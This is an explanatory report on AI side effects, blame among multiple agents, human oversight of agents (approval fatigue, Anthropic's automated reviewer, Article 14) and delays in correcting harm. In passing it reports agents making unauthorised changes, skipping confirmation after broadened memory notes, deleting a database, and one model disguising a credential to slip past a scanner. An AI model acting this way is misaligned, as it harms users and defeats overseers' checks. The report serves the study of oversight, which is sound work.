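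The box-pushing robot had to predict penalties for only six combinations of two features: whether it was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on. Five hundred correct answers is a lot for such a simple task, and real people would not get all 500 right.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that tries to learn more from fewer questions. It groups similar states and asks more often about the groups where its predictions have been wrong. It also chooses among formats such as approval, corrections and demonstrations, based on how likely the person is to answer in each format, how much effort the answer takes and what the robot has learned from earlier answers. In four simulated worlds, this method did as well as the alternatives or better. The best order of formats varied between worlds and would be hard to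 know in advance. Demonstrations helped more before corrections in one world and after them in another.

In a simulated city where the robot could not avoid all damage to the grass, the average cost of reaching the goal was about 36% higher for a robot that had learned about side effects than for one that ignored them (49.2 versus 36.1), though the 49.2 figure has a wide margin of error. This study, too, used simulated human feedback, and it assumed that any answer would be immediate and accurate. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work.

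### Two robots and two exits

All these methods give each action in each state its own penalty and add the penalties up. Some harms don't add up like this. If the tool-hire company has two backups of its database, deleting either one is harmless while the other exists. A person could approve each deletion for a good reason and leave the company with no backup. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that their method can't handle a penalty for a sequence of actions unless it is the sum of penalties for the individual actions. Most work on training AI systems from people's judgements makes the same assumption, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

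A single agent can cope with the backups if its state records how many are left. With several agents, each may know only about its own actions. The harm is then a joint side effect, meaning that it arises only from their combined actions.

Suppose the company's warehouse has two exits and two robots. Robot 1 sometimes parks in front of exit A while it waits for a load, and robot 2 sometimes parks in front of exit B. People can leave as long as one exit is clear. If both are blocked, anyone inside is trapped and could die in a fire, so blocking both exits has a penalty of 10. A supervisor tests each robot while the other is in its bay, sees that people can still get out, and correctly approves the parking spot.

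| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Way out | True penalty | Penalty learned from each robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its bay | In its bay | A and B | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Blocks exit A | In its bay | B | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| In its bay | Blocks exit B | A | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Blocks exit A | Blocks exit B | None | 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

More feedback on the separate robots can't repair the last row. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be any penalties for the two robots' positions that add up to the true penalty in the first three rows. Then

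*r*₁(bay) + *r*₂(bay) = 0,
*r*₁(block) + *r*₂(bay) = 0,
*r*₁(bay) + *r*₂(block) = 0.

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives *r*₁(block) + *r*₂(block) = 0, but the true penalty is 10, so no pair of separate penalties fits all four rows.

The company could forbid either robot from ever blocking an exit. This is the right rule for fire exits, and it barely restricts the robots' work. But someone has to know beforehand which harmless actions become dangerous together, and if the company banned every action that might combine badly with another, the robots could do very little.

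A person also cannot check all the combinations. Ten robots with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions. Checking them two robots at a time takes only 1,125 questions but misses any harm that takes three or more robots to cause. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a paper on the safety of interacting AI agents, makes the general point that individually well-aligned agents can still take part in harmful collective behaviour.

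### Dividing the blame

Even after someone has seen that both exits are blocked, the robots still need to know which of them should move. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a way to divide the joint penalty among the robots so that each can plan by itself again. First, every robot works out the best plan for its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for these plans. If it is too high, a second component splits it into individual penalties, and the robots plan again, with their tasks still taking priority.

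The split depends on what each robot could have changed. Let *P*(*s*) now be the joint penalty when all the robots together are in state *s*, and let *M* be the highest joint penalty possible. *Lᵢ* is the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have brought about by changing only what it controls, while everything else stayed the same. With a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero, robot *i* gets a score *bᵢ* and then a share *Bᵢ* of the penalty:

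*bᵢ* = ½ (*M* + ε + *P*(*s*) − *Lᵢ*)

*Bᵢ* = *P*(*s*) × *bᵢ* / (sum of all the robots' scores)

When both exits are blocked, *P*(*s*) and *M* are both 10. Either robot could have brought the penalty down to 0 by staying in its bay, so each scores ½ (10 + 10 − 0) = 10, ignoring ε, and each gets half the penalty, 5. If robot 2 has broken down in front of exit B and can't move, its *L* is 10 and its score is only 5. Robot 1 then gets two thirds of the penalty, which makes practical sense because only robot 1 can still clear an exit.

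The formula can also blame a robot that had nothing to do with the harm. A third robot working out in the yard can't affect the exits, so its *L* is also 10 and its score is 5. If robots 1 and 2 are both working, the three shares are 4, 4 and 2, so the third robot gets a fifth of the blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian limit this problem by ranking the robots by blame and, in most of their tests, changing the plans of only the top half. A separate problem arises if robot 1's own state doesn't include robot 2's position. Robot 1 then learns that blocking exit A is bad in general, and stays away from exit A even when exit B is clear.

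Blame assignment is faster than the Shapley value, a well-known way of dividing credit fairly. The Shapley value considers every possible group of agents, and 100 agents form about 10³⁰ groups. Blame assignment compares each agent only with its own alternatives, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. For 100 agents, it took 4 minutes in a simulation of underwater robots near coral, 12 minutes in a warehouse and 205 minutes in a kitchen. A version that also predicts penalties for situations the robots haven't met took up to 288 minutes. That is acceptable for planning a warehouse overnight, but too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

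Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tried this slower version on two real robots, in a layout where some harm was inevitable. The robots' rate of side effects fell from 40.33% to 10.33%, while an older method of dividing credit reduced it only to 38.86%.

These tests may have been easier than the two exits. The simulations used a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes things worse. With the formula's constants set to 1, one robot causes a penalty of 0.69 and two cause 1.10, so the first robot does the most damage. Feedback on a single robot would already give some warning, whereas at the exits only the second robot does any damage.

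The method also requires the monitor to have information about the joint penalty, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume comes from its design or from human feedback. Somebody must therefore have considered both exits together and recognised the danger. Two supervisors who are each assigned to one robot can't supply this information, however attentive they are, unless they talk to each other.

### From grids to language-model agents

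The explanation of side effects carries over well to agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, but in 15.2% they made a change the user had not authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included such a change, which checking only the goal would have missed. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. Without those, the figure was 4.1%. The test measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they did damage, so some of the unauthorised changes may have been harmless or even welcome.

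The mathematics carries over less well to an office agent. A robot on a grid has a list of states and a known set of features, whereas an office agent's state includes every email it can read. The agent also doesn't calculate *V*(π) for its plans, so nobody can guarantee that they will stay within a given slack.

Many agents now keep notes about their users from one session to the next, which brings back the biases of feedback in a new form. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The agents wrote this down, and in later sessions they faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changes to payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in 35 to 81% of episodes with the notes, and in less than 1% without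 the notes. A model rated 599 notes for the researchers and judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said.

Like the robot that can't sense the rug, the agent is missing a feature, in this case the chore's low stakes, but unlike the robot, it left that feature out itself when it wrote the note. Better notes would help, but probably not enough. When the agents received the full transcript of the chore, which shows how minor it was, they still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of episodes. Feedback can also make an agent too cautious, much as a correction makes a robot avoid harmless moves. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

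Feedback on side effects also depends on what the observer looks at. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026) compares AI judges that look for harm in different places. In two test environments, a judge that read only the record of the agent's actions found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding the findings of a second judge, which inspected the files and data the agent had changed, raised this to 94%. In a third environment the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. A person who gives feedback after reading only an agent's log may also miss harm, though the study did not test people.

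Blame is the hardest part to transfer, because finding *Lᵢ* requires knowing what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. This is easy to compute on a grid but hard in an office where other people have already answered the emails. Researchers who study failures among language-model agents usually try to find out which agent went wrong, and when. *BLADE* (2026), a method for doing this, identified the right agent in 66.8% of cases on average and the right step in 57.6%. It outperformed the seven methods it was compared with, but a company that relied on it would correct the wrong agent about a third of the time.

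Some of this work also defines the problem so that it excludes joint side effects. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error caused the failure. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents but still assumes that each took faulty steps of its own. When the two robots block both exits, their logs may contain no errors, because a supervisor had approved each parking spot.

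## Whether human reviewers notice harmful actions

People can correct only the harm they notice. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they often miss it. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, which takes more skill than routine work because something unusual has gone wrong. But the operator no longer has routine work to practise on. Bainbridge concluded that the operators of a very reliable system need more training than other operators.

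The tool-hire company would have both problems. The employee who used to merge duplicate records by hand had learned that a father and daughter may share an email address. Her successor has only approved the agent's merges, nearly all of them correct, and may never have learned this.

Reviewers can also miss harmful actions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

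People who watch a machine also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means. When an engine on a China Airlines flight lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the plane rolled to the right and descended steeply. An AI agent that works around a failed step without telling its user can leave them equally unprepared.

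### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measured how often people notice a harmful request from an agent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

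Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the automated reviewer disagreed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
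|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer blocked alone. The testers were therefore of little use even as a second check, since they caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through.

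The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% of those that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been approving requests quickly from the start. But the drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

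Records of real use fit the same explanation. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are inattentive. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic compares the rate with how users respond to plans, which Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they do read some of what an agent presents. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, whereas a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with. The experiment is better evidence of inattention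 because every participant received a command that they should have refused.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product that this result favours, and it published the figures when it announced that it was making the automated reviewer the default for most individual and team plans. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic reported the study. Chance is not a serious worry, because with 1,053 people the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

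The setting matters more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing they cared about if a command deleted everything. A developer whose own unsaved work is at stake has a better reason to read the prompt, and also knows which folders matter. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. This could have made them more careful than usual, or led them to assume that nothing in a test could do real damage. The figure for developers at work may therefore be well above 14%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the automated reviewer.

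The experiment also counts only missed harmful commands. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless, so a fair comparison must include the share of harmless commands that each side blocks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible.

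### What independent experiments found

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that human reviewers did much better. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second had a model review them, and a third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

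The people who wrote standing rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions. The 35 people in this group wrote four rules each and faced 245 such actions in all, of which 148 went ahead. People who judged each action blocked about 60%, or 20.1 percentage points more, and the automated review blocked about 54%, or 14.5 points more. The gap between those two is too small for an experiment of this size to separate from chance.

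Several differences could explain why people caught 60% of the harmful actions in Yan's study and 14% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants had just practised on eight examples, so they were already thinking about consequences. They judged only 18 requests, too few to tire them much, and more than a third were overreaching, so looking closely often revealed a problem. The prompts described each action in everyday words, whereas a coding agent's prompt may show a line of code. Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare and a session can contain dozens of prompts. Even under Yan's favourable conditions, the people who judged every action missed about two in five of the overreaching ones.

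The standing rules failed because participants avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. When asked, participants with rules also approved overreaching actions more readily than those without rules. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment did not test this.

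A reviewer can refuse a dangerous command just by reading it, but an agent's finished work is harder to check because it may not look dangerous. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that visibly failed one. People readily found the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were highly confident when they did. Many were active the whole time but ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it and misread it.

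In interviews with 12 other regular users of AI, some said they had deliberately stopped paying close attention. One called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed their lapse only afterwards. One said that an AI system's citation of an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". A visible failure can restore attention, but an agent's worst errors may not be visible, as at the tool-hire company, where the wrongly closed accounts looked like work done correctly.

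Better records of what the agent did may help less than hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records to check an agent that operates a computer. Checking was difficult partly because the agent's work had assumptions built into it, and because users' own standards for a correct answer were subjective and changed.

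### Whether experienced users supervise less

Six months before its experiment, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which gives a more reassuring account of how people supervise agents. It compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

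This reading is plausible, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found the same range of habits. Some practitioners set limits in advance, some follow the agent as it works, and some review the result afterwards. How closely they look depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show whether experienced users supervise as much as before, because someone who switches off approval prompts can no longer refuse them. Suppose a new user sees two prompts per turn and refuses each with a probability of 3%, the rate that Anthropic later reported. If the refusals are independent, the user refuses at least one prompt in about 6% of turns. An experienced user who has switched off the prompts loses those objections, and the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% makes up for only four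 of the six percentage points. With one prompt per turn, the experienced user would object slightly more often than the new user. Whether experienced users supervise less therefore depends on figures that Anthropic did not publish.

Users also interrupt agents mostly for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections must have prevented damage, but a user who stops a slow agent isn't trying to prevent harm. Counting interruptions therefore can't replace testing whether people notice dangerous actions.

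Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however they are supervised. The product also required manual approval unless users changed the setting, so part of the shift may be people finding the setting they had always wanted. The most experienced users may also have approved automatically, and interrupted often, from their first week. They were unusually heavy users, since the figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

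Experienced users supervise differently, but nobody has shown that they notice as much harm. If people refuse only one dangerous command in seven, as the August experiment suggests, they may lose little protection by giving up the prompts. Watching the agent helps only if they pay attention, and one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

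Anthropic concludes from its data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this advice, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. It proposes asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor agents effectively and step in. That would also have to be measured, and software is an easy case because users can test code before they release it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

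### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and strengthen it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task stop gathering evidence and weighing alternatives themselves, so their judgement weakens. People who use an agent from the start may never develop that judgement. Both groups then approve more of what the agent proposes, including its mistakes.

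Tired reviewers could also affect the agent's training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, which is reasonable when the reviewer is alert, but a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers train on those approvals, the agent learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer less careful. ChatGPT's flattering update shows that training on approval can favor pleasing answers over accurate ones, since users' ratings helped train that model. Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility, and they have no case in which tired approvals made an agent harder to oversee.

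Their evidence for the loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of work. The most direct is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After doctors began using AI to spot growths in the bowel, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a worrying drop in a skill that resembles oversight, because the doctor has to notice something small on a screen. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients before and after could account for part of the fall.

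Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weaker evidence, since these people did less of the writing themselves, which would presumably lower connectivity even if they lost no ability. One of Dissanayake's interviewees also said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI.

Fatigue and loss of skill are different problems. The testers who blocked 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts still knew, an hour or two into the work, what a dangerous command looks like. A break might restore their attention, but it would not restore the knowledge of someone who had not written code for two years. The evidence that people's attention lapses while they oversee agents is fairly strong, but the evidence that doing so for months destroys their skill is still indirect, because none of these studies followed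 such people over time.

Users may learn which of an agent's requests deserve attention, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The people in *Let the Agent Do It?* already vary their scrutiny with the stakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two cases differ, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a running plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Both points have some force, but neither rules out that users will adapt.

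### Proposals for keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to change what reviewers see and employers to change how they work. Many of the proposals are easy to picture at the tool-hire company:

- Before seeing the email agent's classification, the employee reads a few of the messages and records her own. This prevents anchoring, in which people drift towards an answer they have already seen.
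- The agent asks for approval only when judgement is needed, and presents related changes together. A list of 412 closures in one evening invites a question that 412 separate prompts might not.
- The company plants a known error now and then and checks whether the employee catches it. Airports test baggage screeners in this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.
- She regularly cleans up part of the database by hand, takes breaks and swaps duties with a colleague.
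- Nobody who gains from a fast clean-up has the job of approving it.

There is evidence for some of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which making people think before they saw an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it, though people tended to dislike such systems. Users who can choose will probably switch them off, just as a quarter of Claude Code sessions start without prompts. Planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people can learn to score well on a measure of attention without being attentive.

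In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules stopped less overreach, which makes the proposal to define in advance what an agent may do without asking look less promising. The result may depend on who writes the rules. Yan's participants set broad rules for their own simulated day and mostly chose "ask", whereas an engineer at the tool-hire company could deny the agent permission to delete more than fifty records.

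Better displays of the agent's reasoning are a popular alternative, and Mitchell and colleagues accept them as part of the solution. But an explanation can be wrong, and a fluent one can lead reviewers to trust the agent more than they should. A clearer display also doesn't make an employee less tired after six hours of approving requests. Nobody has yet tested the proposals together over several months with people who oversee agents, so their combined effect is unknown.

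### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as employment, education and border control. The requirement would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the tool-hire company's database agent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

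These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

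Article 14 addresses much of what Bainbridge described, and few other laws mention automation bias. But it relies heavily on awareness, which is a weak remedy. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert knew what they ought to do, and the people who missed silent defects in their code felt confident. The article also does not limit how many decisions an overseer may face in an hour, or require the breaks or unassisted practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Employers control most of those conditions, but the provider has the duty to enable awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this uneven division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

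For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently catches 14% of errors, together they catch about 26%. If they overlook the same errors, the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

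Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from a checklist to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A system with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button could pass the checklist even if its overseers approved almost everything. An experiment like Anthropic's, with harmful requests mixed in with real ones, would reveal this. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of harmful actions that a human overseer must catch, so a regulator would still have to decide whether 14% was enough.

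## When human correction comes too late

A reviewer can notice a harmful action and still be too late to prevent most of the damage. The correction delay has three parts, because people have to detect the harm, decide what to do and then act:

*D* = *t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act)

Suppose the tool-hire company's email agent starts closing the wrong accounts at nine in the morning. An employee notices at 9:40. She and her manager take 15 minutes to agree that this isn't a real rush of cancellations, and another five to find someone who can stop the agent. The delay is an hour, and a better stop button would save at most five minutes. After ChatGPT's flattering update, detecting the problem took about three days and rolling back the update took about one.

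Shortening one part of the delay can lengthen another. If the company sets its alarm to go off after five closures instead of fifty, it will learn of problems sooner, but it will also get more false alarms, and its staff will need longer to decide whether each alarm is real.

### Constant harm and spreading harm

The cost of an hour's delay depends on whether the harm causes more harm. Two simplified models with invented numbers show the difference:

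- Constant-rate model: the agent damages *r* records an hour until somebody stops it, so the total is *rD*.
- Spreading model: the damage starts at *r* records an hour, but each damaged record leads to further damage, so the rate grows continuously at a growth rate *g*. After *t* hours it is *re*^(*gt*). The total over the whole delay is (*r*/*g*)(*e*^(*gD*) − 1), which grows as *e*^(*gD*) once the delay is long.

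Let *r* be 10 records an hour in both models and *g* be 1 per hour, so the rate in the spreading model doubles about every 42 minutes.

| Delay | Records damaged at a constant rate | Records damaged if the harm spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 17 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 64 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 536 |
| 8 hours | 80 | 29,800 |

If an agent does damage at a constant rate, stopping it after two hours instead of four halves the damage. If the damage spreads, stopping it two hours earlier prevents 88% of it. When the delay is long, almost two thirds of the spreading damage happens in the last hour. The two kinds of damage look nearly the same after 15 minutes, when stopping the agent would help most. An employee who waits to find out whether the damage is spreading may lose the chance to stop the agent while the damage is still small.

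Neither model stays realistic for long. Spreading harm would damage every record at a company with 3,000 customers in less than six hours. Some harm fits neither model. The agent at PocketOS deleted everything in nine seconds, so a person who reacted after a minute would have saved no more than one who reacted after an hour.

### Knight Capital and the search for a cause

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because a faulty system kept running while staff looked for the cause. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events of 1 August 2012.

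Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that was still on the eighth server. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 had moved the counter that stopped it when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When the market opened, the switch turned on Power Peg, and the eighth server kept sending smaller orders for customers' orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

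Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and exceeding it did not stop any orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell which source these trades were coming from.

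Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. At one point it tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The switch then turned on Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to do this. Some hesitation is understandable, since a disconnected router can't fill customers' orders, but Knight lost an average of over $10 million for each minute the router ran.

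The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It corrected that fault without considering broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### The flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs at many firms reacted to one another and drove US share prices down within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces the start of the crash to a mutual fund. Officials identified the fund as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

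At 2:32 p.m. the fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This is reasonable if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose a volume of 10,000 contracts makes the program sell 900 in the next minute. If the traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

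The price of the contract fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. A person watching a screen could hardly have understood what was happening before those 14 seconds were over.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it eased the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, put the rise at more than 40 points in three minutes, from 1056.75 to 1097. The pause broke the chain of reactions even though the fund's program, which had set it off, kept selling until about 2:51.

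Other automatic pauses did harm. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to stop after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff then had to consider whether their data was wrong and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each firm had good reasons for caution, but a significant number withdrew completely, which left some shares with almost no buyers. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. Some firms returned to manual trading but could follow only some of the shares they usually traded, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

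Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### From trading programs to AI agents

Knight's mistake could happen at any company that runs agents. The staff of the tool-hire company will also want to find out why the email agent is closing accounts before they stop it, and they will lose more records every minute they spend searching. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand who may stop the agent without knowing the cause, and after how many closures. They also need to send warnings to somebody whose job is to read them.

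The flash crash is a looser precedent. It shows that programs can cause harm together while each follows its owner's instructions, and that people may be too slow to intervene. But an exchange is unusually easy to pause, because every order for the contract passes through it and the price gives a quick measure of trouble. The tool-hire company's agents send emails, delete records and pay refunds through systems that belong to different firms, none of which can halt all of them. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, but once an agent has disclosed a customer's address to a stranger, nobody can undo it.

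The fund's program also followed a fixed rule, and it did not look for another market during the five-second pause. An AI agent may look for a way around a block, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a credential to get past a scanner. Automatic limits for agents have to allow for this and for the harm that a stop can do. If the company halts its payments agent between charging a customer and confirming the booking, the customer has paid but has no confirmed booking.

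### One reviewer and a growing queue

An approval prompt removes the delay in correcting the action it covers, because the agent can't take that action until somebody approves it. The agent has to wait instead, and how long it waits depends on how many agents share a reviewer.

Suppose one employee can handle 60 requests an hour on average and each agent sends 5. With *n* agents, 5*n* requests arrive every hour. The standard model of such a queue gives the mean time from sending a request to getting an answer as

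*W* = 1 / (60 − 5*n*) hours.

| Agents | Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
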